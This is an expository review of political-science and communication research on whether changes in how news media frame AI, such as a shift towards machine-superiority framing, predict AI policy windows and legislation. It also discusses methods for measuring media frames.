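# Shifts in Media Framing as Leading Indicators of AI Policy Windows

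## What are policy windows, media frames and leading indicators?

A policy window is a limited period in which policy change becomes possible because a problem, an available solution and political conditions align. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its aspects and so suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. Scholars of politics and communication developed both ideas long before legislatures took up artificial intelligence (AI). Together, these ideas raise the question of whether lasting changes in how journalists and academics describe AI precede laws about it, early and reliably enough to help forecast them.

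Suppose that for years newspapers have mostly written about what AI lacks, such as judgement or common sense (a human-superiority frame). Then, over a year or so, a growing share of articles presents AI as outperforming, surpassing or replacing people (a machine-superiority frame), and the share stays up. Should a forecaster raise their estimate of the chance of a new AI law in the next twelve months? Governments might want to control a technology that surpasses people, but legislatures leave many alarming things alone, and in the best-known theory of why they do so, a change in press coverage is at most one factor.

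### Kingdon's three streams

That theory is the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon set out in a 1984 book on the US federal government. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes three separate streams: a policymaker notices a problem, officials develop options, and the policymaker chooses one. The streams can run in any order, but they have to meet before policy changes much. Kingdon rejected the idea that these steps happen in sequence and end with the policymaker picking the best option.

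The problem stream holds the conditions that policymakers have come to see as problems. There are always far more conditions than anyone can attend to, and sudden changes get more notice than conditions that are bad but steady. In Cairney and Zahariadis's example, a jump in unemployment from 6 to 10 percent is an issue, while unemployment that has always been 10 percent is not. A focusing event, which is sudden and visible like a plane crash, can also draw attention. But even a major event may not hold attention unless it reinforces a worry that people already had.

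Solutions develop slowly in the policy stream. Civil servants, academics and interest-group analysts float proposals, criticise them and revise them, often for years. The proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable, and acceptable both to specialists and to the politicians who would have to vote for them. Because attention shifts much faster than proposals can be drafted, advocates usually prepare a proposal first and then look for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. A burst of worried articles about AI is therefore weak evidence that a law is coming if no workable bill is ready.

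The politics stream consists of changes of government, the balance among interest groups, and what Kingdon called the national mood. By this he meant the climate of opinion as politicians and officials perceive it, not simply poll results. They may judge that climate partly from newspapers.

In Kingdon's account, policy entrepreneurs have to join the streams when a window opens. These are people inside or outside government who put time, money and reputation into a proposal they favour. They use the open window to persuade policymakers that the proposal addresses the problem currently getting attention.

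Windows can open on schedule, when a budget falls due or an old law comes up for renewal, or without warning, after a disaster or a surprising election. To look for regularity in Canada, Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, counted mentions of six issues, among them acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment, in the federal parliament's debates and committees between 1977 and 1992. He then applied spectral analysis, a technique that breaks a series into regular waves. All six series of debate mentions showed fairly strong cycles rather than the white noise that would be expected if windows opened at random. The cycles were annual and half-yearly for acid rain, and five-monthly and 30-monthly for capital punishment. Some of them may simply reflect the parliamentary calendar, since members cannot raise an issue during a recess, but that hardly matters for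 forecasting. A good part of political attention may follow a timetable, and forecasters can predict that part from a calendar without tracking media coverage.

Most windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, summarizing Kingdon, lists the usual reasons a window can close without a new law: the problem seems fixed, people decide the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, key people leave, or no single proposal emerges. Maricopa Community Colleges' open textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* uses US gun control as an example. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 63 percent of American adults wanted stricter gun sale laws, and universal background checks had over 90 percent support. After a mass shooting, support for new laws could jump by as much as 20 percent. Public interest then generally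 faded within a month, much faster than a bill moves, and Congress had still not acted.

Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats this gap as a separate puzzle and asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas. Kingdon designed his framework to explain how issues get onto the agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe its use for later stages, such as decision-making and implementation, as an extension that other scholars have suggested. So even a perfect forecast of a window, in Kingdon's original sense, would show only that politicians will take an issue seriously, not whether they will legislate.

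### Frames, salience and tone

Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that scholars used the word "frame" casually and proposed a definition. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. In that frame, certain civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, "atheistic aggression" was the moral judgement and US support for the other side was the remedy. A text can contain a frame without all four elements, and many sentences contain none of them.

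Entman illustrates how much wording can matter with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the cautious programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the same outcome was worded as 400 deaths, 22 percent chose it. The subjects had only two options, a single short description and no pressure from a political party, so the result may not carry over to legislatures. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences what the audience thinks.

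By his standard, the machine-superiority frame is rather incomplete, because "AI surpasses doctors" is a comparison with no culprit or remedy. One reader may conclude that the government should restrain the technology, another that hospitals should buy it sooner. A shift towards this frame could therefore come before stricter rules or looser ones. Anyone who expects it to forecast regulation also needs to explain which remedy readers and politicians will attach to it.

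Framing is also easy to confuse with two things that are simpler to count. Here is one invented headline, written three ways:

- AI beats doctors at reading scans, to patients' relief
- AI beats doctors at reading scans, to patients' alarm
- Doctors beat AI at reading scans, to patients' relief

Replacing "relief" with "alarm" changes the tone, meaning how favourable or unfavourable the text sounds, and leaves the machine-superiority frame in place. Making AI and the doctors change places keeps the tone warm but turns the frame into one of human superiority. Salience, the amount of attention an issue gets, is not in the wording at all. It depends on whether one newspaper runs the story or forty do. (Entman uses "salience" differently, for the prominence of a piece of information within a text.)

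A program that scores happy and unhappy words would group the two "relief" headlines together, although they make opposite claims about AI. Entman objected to this kind of scoring in 1993, arguing that coders who add up positive and negative messages, without asking which are prominent and how they fit together, may misrepresent what most readers take away. Tone and frame do overlap somewhat, since moral judgement is one of his four functions of framing and "alarm" leans towards a moral judgement. A count of articles that mention AI would treat all three headlines the same. A product launch can multiply the number of such articles without changing the share that uses each frame. If a law follows, a study that measured only the number of articles or only the share using each frame could easily attribute an effect of salience to framing, or the reverse.

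### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The language of indicators comes from economics, where researchers have compiled lists of them since the 1930s. The Conference Board, a research organisation, took over the official US indexes in 1995. Its *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* sorts economic series by the timing of their movements. Leading indicators, such as new orders, housing permits and stock prices, tend to change direction before the economy as a whole. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy and define the business cycle. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, change direction afterwards.

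A measure of AI framing could turn out to be any of these. The machine-superiority frame might spread in the months before a bill. It might spread while legislators debate the bill, or only once reporters are covering the finished law and quoting its sponsors. Yearly totals that rise together cannot separate these cases. Nor is coming first enough. To count as a leading indicator, the measure has to improve the forecast beyond what a forecaster already knows from the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs anyway, and from the outcome's own recent past. (Tests of Granger causality check the last of these.)

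A leading indicator also has to be available in time. Before a revision in 2001, the Conference Board's composite indexes usually reflected data that were two months old on publication, and its staff changed the method to cut this delay by at least two weeks. The delay is worse for framing research that relies on academic writing, because a journal article may appear long after it was written. If a framing shift precedes a bill by three months but researchers need six months to detect it, they will find it too late to predict the bill.

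Forecasting is much easier for economists in one respect, because they have coincident series that measure what they are trying to forecast. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, also determines the official dates of each expansion and contraction, whereas nobody keeps official dates for policy windows.

### What is there to forecast?

Nobody observes an open policy window directly, so researchers count something visible as a proxy, as Howlett did with mentions in parliament. The possible proxies differ a good deal in what politicians must do to produce them.

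| Outcome | What researchers can count | What it takes besides attention |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and hearings | Mentions in debates, committee sessions | One interested member or committee |
| Bills introduced | Bills on the subject in each session | A sponsor and a draft |
| Laws adopted | Bills that become law | A proposal that a majority will accept |
| Rules weakened or delayed | Repeals, amendments, postponed start dates | An existing or pending rule, and politicians willing to retreat from it |

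An indicator drawn from the press is most likely to work for predicting speeches, which take little effort, can follow the news within days, and are numerous enough for a statistical test. Bills are harder to predict, partly because a member may introduce one to make a point without expecting it to pass. In the United States, advocates also often attach their proposals to bills already in progress, as Cairney and Zahariadis point out, so counting bills by title will miss some proposals.

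Adopted laws are rare, and they depend on slow drafting and on who holds power. Media coverage may have little effect on either. An indicator could therefore detect a real rise in political interest but be wrong by years about when a law will pass, or predict a law that never passes. How readily political discussion leads to law also varies between political systems. In Britain a single party can dominate both Parliament and the legislative process, while in the European Union several institutions share power. A framing measure that gave useful warning of laws in one might give none in the other.

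Any dataset should record policy retreats in a separate column. If a researcher counts every change as "policy change", a year in which a government adopts strict rules looks the same as one in which it postpones them. This is a serious worry for AI because the machine-superiority frame is thin, so talk of powerful machines can support arguments both for control and for not falling behind.

Some policy changes fall outside all four categories. Maricopa Community Colleges describes how polls found 66 percent of Americans opposed separating migrant children from their parents at the border, and how President Trump then ended the practice by executive order. Support for same-sex marriage rose from 44 percent in 2010 to over 60 percent about five years later, and the law changed through individual states and then, in 2015, the Supreme Court. A forecaster who tracked only Acts of Congress would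 have missed both changes.

### The circularity problem

Analysts need to choose the stand-in for a policy window before they know whether a law will pass. Otherwise they can look back after it passes, find a crisis, a willing minister and some striking headlines, and conclude that a window had opened. Cairney and Zahariadis report the complaint of the political scientist Paul Sabatier and others that windows appear as "deus ex machina in ex post argumentation", meaning that they are brought in after the fact to explain the outcome. Cairney and Zahariadis also ask, "How do we know that a window has opened?", and concede that scholars in their own tradition have not fully answered. If the law is the only evidence for the window, the statement that laws follow windows can never be false, and a claim that framing predicted the window shows only that somebody found suitable articles from the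 right year.

DeLeo and colleagues note that reviewers still fault studies in this tradition for failing to define and measure their key concepts consistently. They quote an earlier review which found that analysts used the same terms but defined them differently. In *How to conduct a multiple streams study*, Zohlnhöfer, Herweg and Zahariadis (2022) offer guidance on testing the framework's hypotheses.

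One defence is to decide what counts as a window before looking at what followed. This is easy for elections and scheduled renewals, because their dates don't depend on the outcome. For windows that open with a new problem, the researcher needs evidence from the time, such as speeches or interviews, that policymakers thought the problem required action. The dataset also has to include windows that produced no policy change and framing shifts that no law followed.

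A hypothetical case shows why it matters to count false alarms, when a frame gains ground but no law follows. Suppose a country adopts five AI laws in ten years, each in a different half-year, and the machine-superiority frame gains ground throughout the decade. The frame will have risen in the six months before every law, but also before each of the fifteen half-years in which no law passed. A forecaster who predicted a law whenever the frame rose would be right five times in twenty, which is no better than the base rate, the share of half-years in which a law passed.

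## Why might framing change before policy, and why might it change after?

When a frame becomes more common shortly before a law passes, the coverage may have helped bring about the law. But journalists may also have taken the frame from the officials who were drafting the law, or a single event may have prompted both the coverage and the law. Political scientists have described how each can happen, and the best-known account of framing changing before policy uses nuclear power as its example.

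### Nuclear power and punctuated equilibrium

A policy image is the way people understand and discuss a policy. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones made it central to their 1993 book on American politics, and *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) retells the case of US nuclear power. At first, a small circle of committees, agencies and interest groups, called a subsystem, made nuclear policy while few outsiders took an interest. People associated nuclear power with economic growth and prosperity. Then worries about health risks and environmental disasters gave it a negative image. The subject moved from the subsystem onto the wider political agenda, and the government severely limited nuclear power.

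Baumgartner and Jones use the term punctuated equilibrium for a general pattern in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes a lot in a short burst. In their explanation, governments cannot attend to everything at once, so they leave most subjects to specialists, who adjust policy a little at a time and resist anything larger (negative feedback). Once outsiders take notice, each reaction can draw more attention, and change speeds up (positive feedback). If this is right, policy will not change in proportion to framing. A new frame could spread for years with no effect, and then one more small increase could coincide with a large change in the law. A forecaster who fits a straight line to such data will miss this pattern. Wolfe and colleagues object to simple linear models on similar grounds.

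A new frame can redefine a problem without changing anyone's preferences. In an example from Wolfe and colleagues, a building project in an economic stimulus package can look like a way to support growth or like wasteful spending. A legislator may accept both descriptions and vote according to whichever seems more important at the time. Wolfe and colleagues think news coverage has very little influence on what members of Congress prefer but a large influence on what they pay attention to. On this view, a wave of articles about AI surpassing office workers would not make a free-market senator favor regulation, but it might lead the senator to treat an AI bill as a bill about jobs.

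Redefinition also gives new people a reason to join in. E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the losing side in a dispute tries to widen it, and has to reframe the issue to interest more people. Newspapers offer a large audience, and specialist publications can help too. In a 1986 book on child abuse policy, Barbara Nelson credited advocates with turning a private matter into a public problem by using medical journals as well as the mass media. Her example suggests that academic writing about AI is worth tracking alongside the news.

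As more participants get involved, an issue may reach a new venue, meaning another committee, agency, court or level of government with the power to act on it. Disputes over nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco all spread beyond their original subsystems to other congressional committees and the courts, and policy changed. Advocates look for venues whose members already sympathise with them. A science committee might see software that outperforms radiologists as an achievement to fund, while a labour committee might see it as a threat to employment.

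Coverage may also change politicians' perception of the public mood, which Kingdon placed in his politics stream. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, consider this the main reason politicians take up issues from the press. Politicians assume that coverage shapes or reflects public opinion, so they respond to the opinion they infer from it, whether or not the public's views have changed. Walgrave and Van Aelst cite a 1983 experiment in which policymakers who watched a television news report came to see its topic as more important and government action as more urgent. They suggest that politicians with few polls to consult rely more on the press.

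However, nuclear power may be a poor guide to AI. According to Wolfe and colleagues, reframing is difficult in established fields because Washington's policy experts already know the possible arguments. *Narratives in the nascent policy subsystem of AI biometrics* describes US federal policy on technologies such as facial recognition as a subsystem still in formation, without established coalitions. A new frame should meet less resistance there, but there is also no closed group whose collapse would set off rapid change. Also, the image of nuclear power went from favourable to unfavourable, so tone and frame changed together and the likely direction of policy was clear. It is less clear with the machine-superiority frame, which can appear with either tone.

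### Coverage that follows policy

Baumgartner and Jones wrote that "media attention sometimes precedes and sometimes follows changes in attention by government agencies." Kingdon was more sceptical of the media's influence. After interviewing policymakers in Washington, he concluded that the media mostly report what the government is already doing and that examples of independent influence are fairly rare. Jack Walker had found in 1977 that *The New York Times* followed the Senate's work on three safety laws rather than leading it.

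Framing might change after policy partly because reporters get much of their political news from officials. They also tend to match the range of views in their stories to the disagreements among those officials, a habit that researchers call indexing. If senators start arguing about whether AI will replace workers, that frame will spread through the news because reporters quote senators. Kingdon also noticed that the press prefers spectacular stories, and that these tend to come at the end of policymaking.

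Wolfe and colleagues reasonably object to Kingdon's evidence because his interviewees were as likely to be the source of a news story as its target. They may see little influence in coverage that repeats what they told a reporter. Yet if newspapers ignored an issue, advocates could hardly mobilise the public around it.

Coverage can also follow decisions the government has already taken. Wlezien and Soroka (2024), in *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, looked for this in US spending on defence, welfare and health between 1980 and 2018. They used the yearly change in congressional appropriations, along with survey answers on whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. To measure coverage, they searched 17 newspapers for sentences about spending in each area and subtracted mentions of decreases from mentions of increases. They then used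 Granger causality tests to see whether each series helped predict the others.

In comparisons of whole years, public opinion predicted the next year's coverage. The estimates from coverage to policy and from policy to coverage were both positive but not statistically significant. When the fiscal year was split in two, coverage in the first six months, before Congress made most of its budget decisions, predicted those decisions about as strongly as public opinion did (standardized coefficients of 0.23 and 0.24). The decisions in turn predicted coverage in the last six months, though only at the looser 10 percent significance level.

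Wlezien and Soroka still conclude that the media reflect opinion and policy more than they affect them, because the apparent effects of coverage depended on the choice of model, while the evidence that coverage reflects opinion and policy did not. The effect on spending disappeared when they included coverage from late in the same year. That test is demanding because late coverage partly describes the spending decision itself. A forecaster also would not have that coverage in time.

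The result for early coverage is more encouraging for forecasting than Wlezien and Soroka's conclusion suggests, but it is modest. Coverage, opinion and the previous year's budget change together accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in budget changes. They also measured the reported direction of spending, not frames. And Congress has to set budgets every year regardless of coverage, but it can go years without passing an AI law.

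Policy can affect later coverage through public opinion too. In the same data, public support for more spending fell after spending rose, a reaction political scientists compare to a thermostat. Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left* adds, citing an earlier book by the same two researchers, that television and newspapers usually give people a good cumulative signal of where national policy is heading. A shift in AI framing a year after a strict law might therefore be a reaction to that law rather than an early sign of the next one.

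A single event can move both coverage and policy. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, news coverage gave environmental and fishing advocates an opening to promote their account of the problem, and legislators then revised oil pollution laws. Journalists and legislators were both responding to the spill, even though the coverage came first.

Cause and effect are harder to separate in US crime policy. Violent crime rose rapidly from the late 1960s, and press coverage, public concern and congressional attention rose with it. But federal spending on crime began its longest climb only in the mid-1980s, and the cycle of coverage and new policy continued after crime stopped rising. Wolfe and colleagues think coverage helped keep the cycle going but did not cause the original shift in Congress's agenda.

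### Can attention slow a law down?

If coverage does come first and brings in new participants, it may also delay the law. In a 2012 article, Wolfe studied bills from the 109th US Congress (2005–06) that became law. She used event history analysis, which estimates how different factors affect the time until an event. After she controlled for other factors, bills that received more media attention took longer to pass, although at high levels of coverage this effect faded over time. She attributes the delay to the same widening of the dispute that can lead to major change, because legislators have to deal with new people and their new definitions of the problem.

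Wolfe and colleagues report that coverage had no direct effect on whether a bill passed, but their sample included only bills that became law, so it is weak evidence on that point. Grossmann's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking* discusses research by John Lovett, who found that coverage leads more backbenchers to intervene. Their involvement makes the issue still more prominent, which makes it harder for party leaders to pass the bill.

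In the master's thesis *Braking for Immigrants*, Schuck (2025) tried to separate the amount of media attention from its framing. Schuck studied immigration bills in Congress from 2009 to 2020 and counted the seconds that CNN, Fox and MSNBC spent on immigration in general and on "illegal immigration" in particular. General coverage made no detectable difference to a bill's chances of passing, but more coverage of "illegal immigration" was associated with slightly lower chances (p = 0.035).

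Forecasters need this distinction, but the result is fragile. Only 20 bills in the statistical model passed. Coverage also seems to have accumulated while a bill was pending, since the bill with the highest total lasted 675 days. If so, longer-lasting bills would show more coverage even if the coverage had no effect on them.

A framing shift could make politicians more likely to take up an AI bill and also make the bill slower to pass. A researcher testing whether framing predicts policy would wrongly conclude that the shift had done nothing if they looked only for new laws within six months.

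### When do politicians respond to the press?

Walgrave and Van Aelst tried to explain why studies of agenda-setting, the influence of one actor's attention on what others treat as important, had contradictory results. Of 19 studies of the media's influence on politicians, almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one, and four hardly any.

Much of the disagreement arose because researchers counted different things as politics. All the researchers who found strong effects had looked at symbolic agendas, such as a president's speeches and press releases, which need not lead to any change in policy. Those who looked at legislation or spending found much less influence. Walgrave and Van Aelst expect members of parliament to react quickly but symbolically, and governments to react slowly but with real measures. They expect fast and substantial reactions only from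 strong presidents.

They also list conditions that should make the press more influential. One is that the issue is new, so politicians have not settled on a position. Another is that people cannot observe the issue themselves and depend on the news. Coverage should have more effect when it is negative or points clearly to a solution. Influence should be greatest when different outlets all cover the issue, frame it the same way and continue to report on it, and least during election campaigns, when parties give journalists large amounts of their own material.

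AI met the first condition when politicians began to consider it. The machine-superiority frame fits the other conditions less well, because it can be positive and does not point to a solution. The conditions are hypotheses drawn from scattered findings, and Walgrave and Van Aelst call the list a preliminary theory.

*Bottom Up?*, an analysis of over 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that US state legislators respond to local concerns and regional media as well as national debates. A framing measure built only from national newspapers may therefore miss part of what influences state AI laws.

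### An experiment with state legislators

It is hard to tell from observational studies who influenced whom. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, avoided this problem by running an experiment. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the message.

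Each version combined one type of content with one frame, which emphasised either technological competition or ethical implications. The content was a narrative, expert information with a fact sheet, or, for the control group, only background on the think tank and a link to its website. One narrative, for example, described rivalry between the United States and China, and another described how facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. The researchers measured engagement by recording whether legislators clicked on the links and whether they registered for or attended a webinar on AI that December.

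*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and narratives increased it by 34 percent. These are relative increases. If, hypothetically, 10 percent of the control group had engaged, narratives would have raised this to 13.4 percent, not 44 percent. Despite the higher figure for narratives, the paper concludes only that they worked as well as expert information.

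*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that legislators engaged as much with ethical messages as with economic ones, regardless of party. This is a problem for forecasting policy from framing. Adding a story or some facts about AI did increase engagement. Engagement was also higher in states with less experience of AI policy, which fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's expectation about new issues.

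Schiff and Schiff call the narratives persuasive, but a click shows only that a legislator is interested, not that they agree. A legislator might open a story about a wrongful arrest, attend the webinar and still vote against regulating facial recognition. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that narrative messages can even undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

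The experiment is weaker evidence about news coverage, which reaches legislators as many competing articles over months rather than as a direct email from one organisation with a link to click. Some of the influence of coverage may come through voters, colleagues and lobbyists. None of the six versions of the email compared AI's abilities with those of humans, and the researchers did not measure whether the emails affected bills or votes. The finding about party may also be out of date. Schiff (2025), in *How new issues become polarized*, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan but that later developments have called this into question. To learn whether coverage leads legislators, researchers have to follow both over time. Schiff took a similar approach in *Is technology governance changing* (2024), but studied how public discussion, rather than news coverage,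 influences policymakers.

### What would each route look like in the data?

Each route implies an order of events and some further evidence that researchers can look for.

| Route | Expected order | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The frame redefines the problem | News framing, then speeches and bills that use the same frame | Politicians adopt the frame even if the number of articles stays level |
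| The frame brings in new participants and venues | News framing, then new witnesses or committees, then bills | Hearings move to bodies that had not dealt with AI before, and bills may pass slowly |
| The frame changes the presumed public mood | News framing, then quick public statements | Politicians cite public concern even if polls have not moved |
| Reporters follow official debate | Speeches and drafts, then news framing | The frame appears mainly in articles that quote officials |
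| Coverage follows finished policy | Decision, then news framing | The shift is concentrated in articles about the new rule |
| One event moves both | Event, then news framing and political activity close together | Framing stops predicting policy once the researcher accounts for the event |

Whether framing appears to change before or after policy can depend on which date is used for the policy. Suppose officials spend two years on a law, and reporters pick up its framing from them after six months. The framing shift then comes eighteen months before the final vote, but six months after the work began. A researcher who records only the vote will wrongly conclude that the press changed its framing first. The shift may still be useful to a forecaster, because it can give warning of a law without having caused it. But anyone who read the officials' documents could have had the same warning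 up to six months earlier.

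## How is the framing of AI measured?

To find out whether a framing shift came before a law, researchers need to know what share of AI coverage used the frame each week or month. To measure this from newspaper archives, they have to decide which articles count as AI coverage, which of those use the frame, and how far to trust these decisions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) points out that large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still a small field. Researchers have made these choices in quite different ways.

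### Which articles count as AI coverage?

The choice of search term affects which articles are analysed. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) searched eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers for the full phrase "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. It excluded the abbreviation "AI" because it returned too many irrelevant matches, such as authors' initials, and so missed articles that use only the abbreviation.

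*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), accepted either form. It searched 7.9 million articles that 325 US sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied about 43 percent of the AI articles, while *The New York Times* supplied 3 percent. The database did not include *The Wall Street Journal* or *The Washington Post*. Results from this corpus therefore partly reflect how companies advertise AI.

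Whether to delete duplicate articles depends on the research question. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 15,539 articles from 18 popular news websites and kept 6,055. They removed 4,827 complete or near-complete copies, 4,525 pages that did not mention AI in the body of the article, and 132 articles in other languages. If forty websites carry the same agency story, one journalist chose the frame, but readers of all forty saw it. Walgrave and Van Aelst expected the press to influence politicians most when many outlets frame an issue the same way, so a forecaster should probably keep one copy to measure the frame and record the number of copies separately.

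A corpus that suits close reading may be useless for a time series. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) used at most 100 stories from each outlet to compare English and Spanish coverage fairly. The Spanish stories came from the newspapers' own search engines, which favoured recent stories. Monthly totals from such a sample would partly reflect the 100-story limit and the search engines.

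Many articles mention AI only in passing. Zai and colleagues' coders dropped articles that had no storyline about AI, such as event listings, leaving 1,588 of 2,594. A frame used in 300 articles would have a share of 12 percent of the larger set and 19 percent of the smaller one. Either denominator is defensible, provided that the researcher uses the same one every month.

### What exactly should coders look for?

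Coders need a codebook, a written set of rules for deciding whether an article uses a frame. For the machine-superiority frame, the rules would have to settle cases like these invented headlines:

- Could AI outdo your radiologist?
- Fears that AI will outperform lawyers are overblown, says judge
- New AI model beats last year's by 20 points

The first is only a question. The second mentions machine superiority to deny it, but doesn't quite claim that lawyers are better. The third doesn't mention any humans.

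FrameNet, a linguistic database of the situations that words describe, has a useful template for such cases. Its entry for surpassing, which PreMOn's *Surpassing* reproduces, has separate roles for the thing that is higher on a scale, the thing it exceeds, and the attribute on which they differ. A coder who has to fill in all three can tell "AI beats doctors at reading scans" from "doctors beat AI at reading scans", and will notice that the third headline compares two machines. Coders need a separate rule for replacement, because an employer may replace a person with a machine that is worse but cheaper.

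Without such rules, opposite claims can end up in one category. Paganoni and Becerra's "AI versus human" narrative includes a headline about whether a computer could devise a theory of everything, Noam Chomsky's argument that programs like ChatGPT lack distinctively human faculties, and warnings of extinction. The narrative's share could rise because claims on either side became more common, so it cannot show a shift from human superiority to machine superiority.

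### Dictionaries and CSET's four frames

The simplest way to code thousands of articles is with a dictionary, a list of words or patterns for a program to find. Anyone can inspect the list, and the program applies it the same way to every article. Schiff also used dictionaries in his research on policymakers.

Imbrie and colleagues wrote search queries for four frames. The competition frame presents AI development as a race between countries or companies. An article counted towards this frame if it mentioned AI within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry". The other three frames were killer robots, a world without work (the closest of the four to machine superiority) and an economic gold rush.

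The queries found at least one of these frames in only 3,207 of the 125,567 AI articles, or 2.6 percent. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, followed by world without work (688), economic gold rush (670) and killer robots (480). Most of the other articles had no identifiable frame, according to Imbrie and colleagues. Many simply reported what AI companies were doing.

The competition frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, declined, and then levelled out through 2020, when it was 1.3 percent. Imbrie and colleagues also write that the share increased between 2012 and 2020, which is possible if it was below 1.3 percent in 2012. The "killer robots" frame was nearly as common as competition in 2015 but had fallen to 0.2 percent by 2020. The "world without work" frame also peaked in 2015, and "economic gold rush" peaked in 2018.

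Of the 1,702 occurrences of the competition frame, 728 came from 2020. If those made up 1.3 percent of AI articles that year, there were about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, over two-fifths of the nine-year total. A graph of counts would show the competition frame surging while its share was flat, because AI had become more salient but its framing had hardly changed.

A strict dictionary produces both false positives and false negatives. "AI helps doctors battle cancer" matches because "battle" is close enough to "AI", though the sentence doesn't describe a race. "Beijing is catching up with Washington on AI" does describe one, but without any of the listed words. Imbrie and colleagues left "terminator" out of the killer robots query because it produced too many false positives, but they kept "existential risk" and "autonomy", which also appear in articles unrelated to weapons.

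To look for missed articles, the researchers read a sample of 250 unflagged articles and found six that the queries might have missed. At that rate of 2.4 percent, the queries would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 unflagged articles, almost as many as they found. This is not reassuring, although the researchers treat it that way. The sample is also too small to determine the number precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 6,000. In the brief, the researchers do not estimate how many articles the queries flagged wrongly.

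Reading keyword matches in context helps exclude false ones. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) searched British news for 235 words and phrases, then checked each match by hand and discarded those that a negation had reversed. She had 488 articles to check. Checking 125,000 would take a large team or a second program.

### Topic models, and a comparison with human coders

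A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same articles, and the researcher then decides what each group is about. Because the model doesn't need a list of terms, it can turn up themes that nobody had thought to search for.

Zai and colleagues tested how well the method can substitute for human judgement. Eleven trained coders read the articles, from November 2020 to November 2022, and assigned each storyline about AI to one of six frames. Separately, the researchers ran a model that sorted words into 100 topics and labelled each topic positive, neutral or negative. Two of the researchers then matched the topics to the same six frames using each topic's 15 most characteristic words. For example, they assigned a topic with the words "firm, investor, boom, venture, nvidia" to economic optimism. To identify speakers, the researchers used a program that finds the names of people and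 organisations.

| Share of the total | Human coders | Automated methods |
|---|---|---|
| Progress frame | 35.5% | 29.6% |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty frame | 16% | 8.3% |
| Economic consequences frame | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| Journalists as speakers | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Political actors as speakers | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The coders and the model found fairly similar shares for each frame except uncertainty, but they differed on the positions within the frames. In the progress and economic frames, the coders found mostly favourable views of AI, while the model found mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this difference to the model's reliance on the sentiment of word combinations without their context.

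The error about speakers is even worse for anyone trying to tell whether reporters took a frame from officials. The program counted politicians as speakers when they were only mentioned, and it missed journalists, who rarely name themselves in their articles. These errors would have made AI coverage from this period look ten times as political as the coders thought it was.

The coders' agreement with one another was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Zai and colleagues also report 0.83 and 0.91 for the automated analysis, but those figures describe how often two people agreed when sorting the program's topics and names, not whether the program agreed with the coders. Similar overall shares don't show that agreement either, since two methods can each assign 30 percent of coverage to a frame and choose different articles.

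Other researchers doubt that topic models find frames. Graves-Sandriman complains that some studies of technology news present a list of topics as a list of frames, and *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) cites surveys that make the same criticism. A single topic, such as "AI and healthcare", can contain opposing frames, with doctors beating AI in some stories and losing to it in others. Preparing the text can make this problem worse. Paganoni and Becerra kept only the nouns before running their model, which reduces "AI beats doctors" and "doctors beat AI" to the same two words.

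### Frame semantics

Ryazanov and colleagues took grammar into account. They used LOME, a program trained on FrameNet, to label the situation in each sentence that mentioned AI and each participant's role in it. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", LOME labels a warning, with the artists as the speaker and the use of the images as the topic. Linguists call such a situation a semantic frame, which is much narrower than a news frame in Entman's sense. In principle, the same technique could distinguish articles in which AI surpasses people from those in which people surpass AI.

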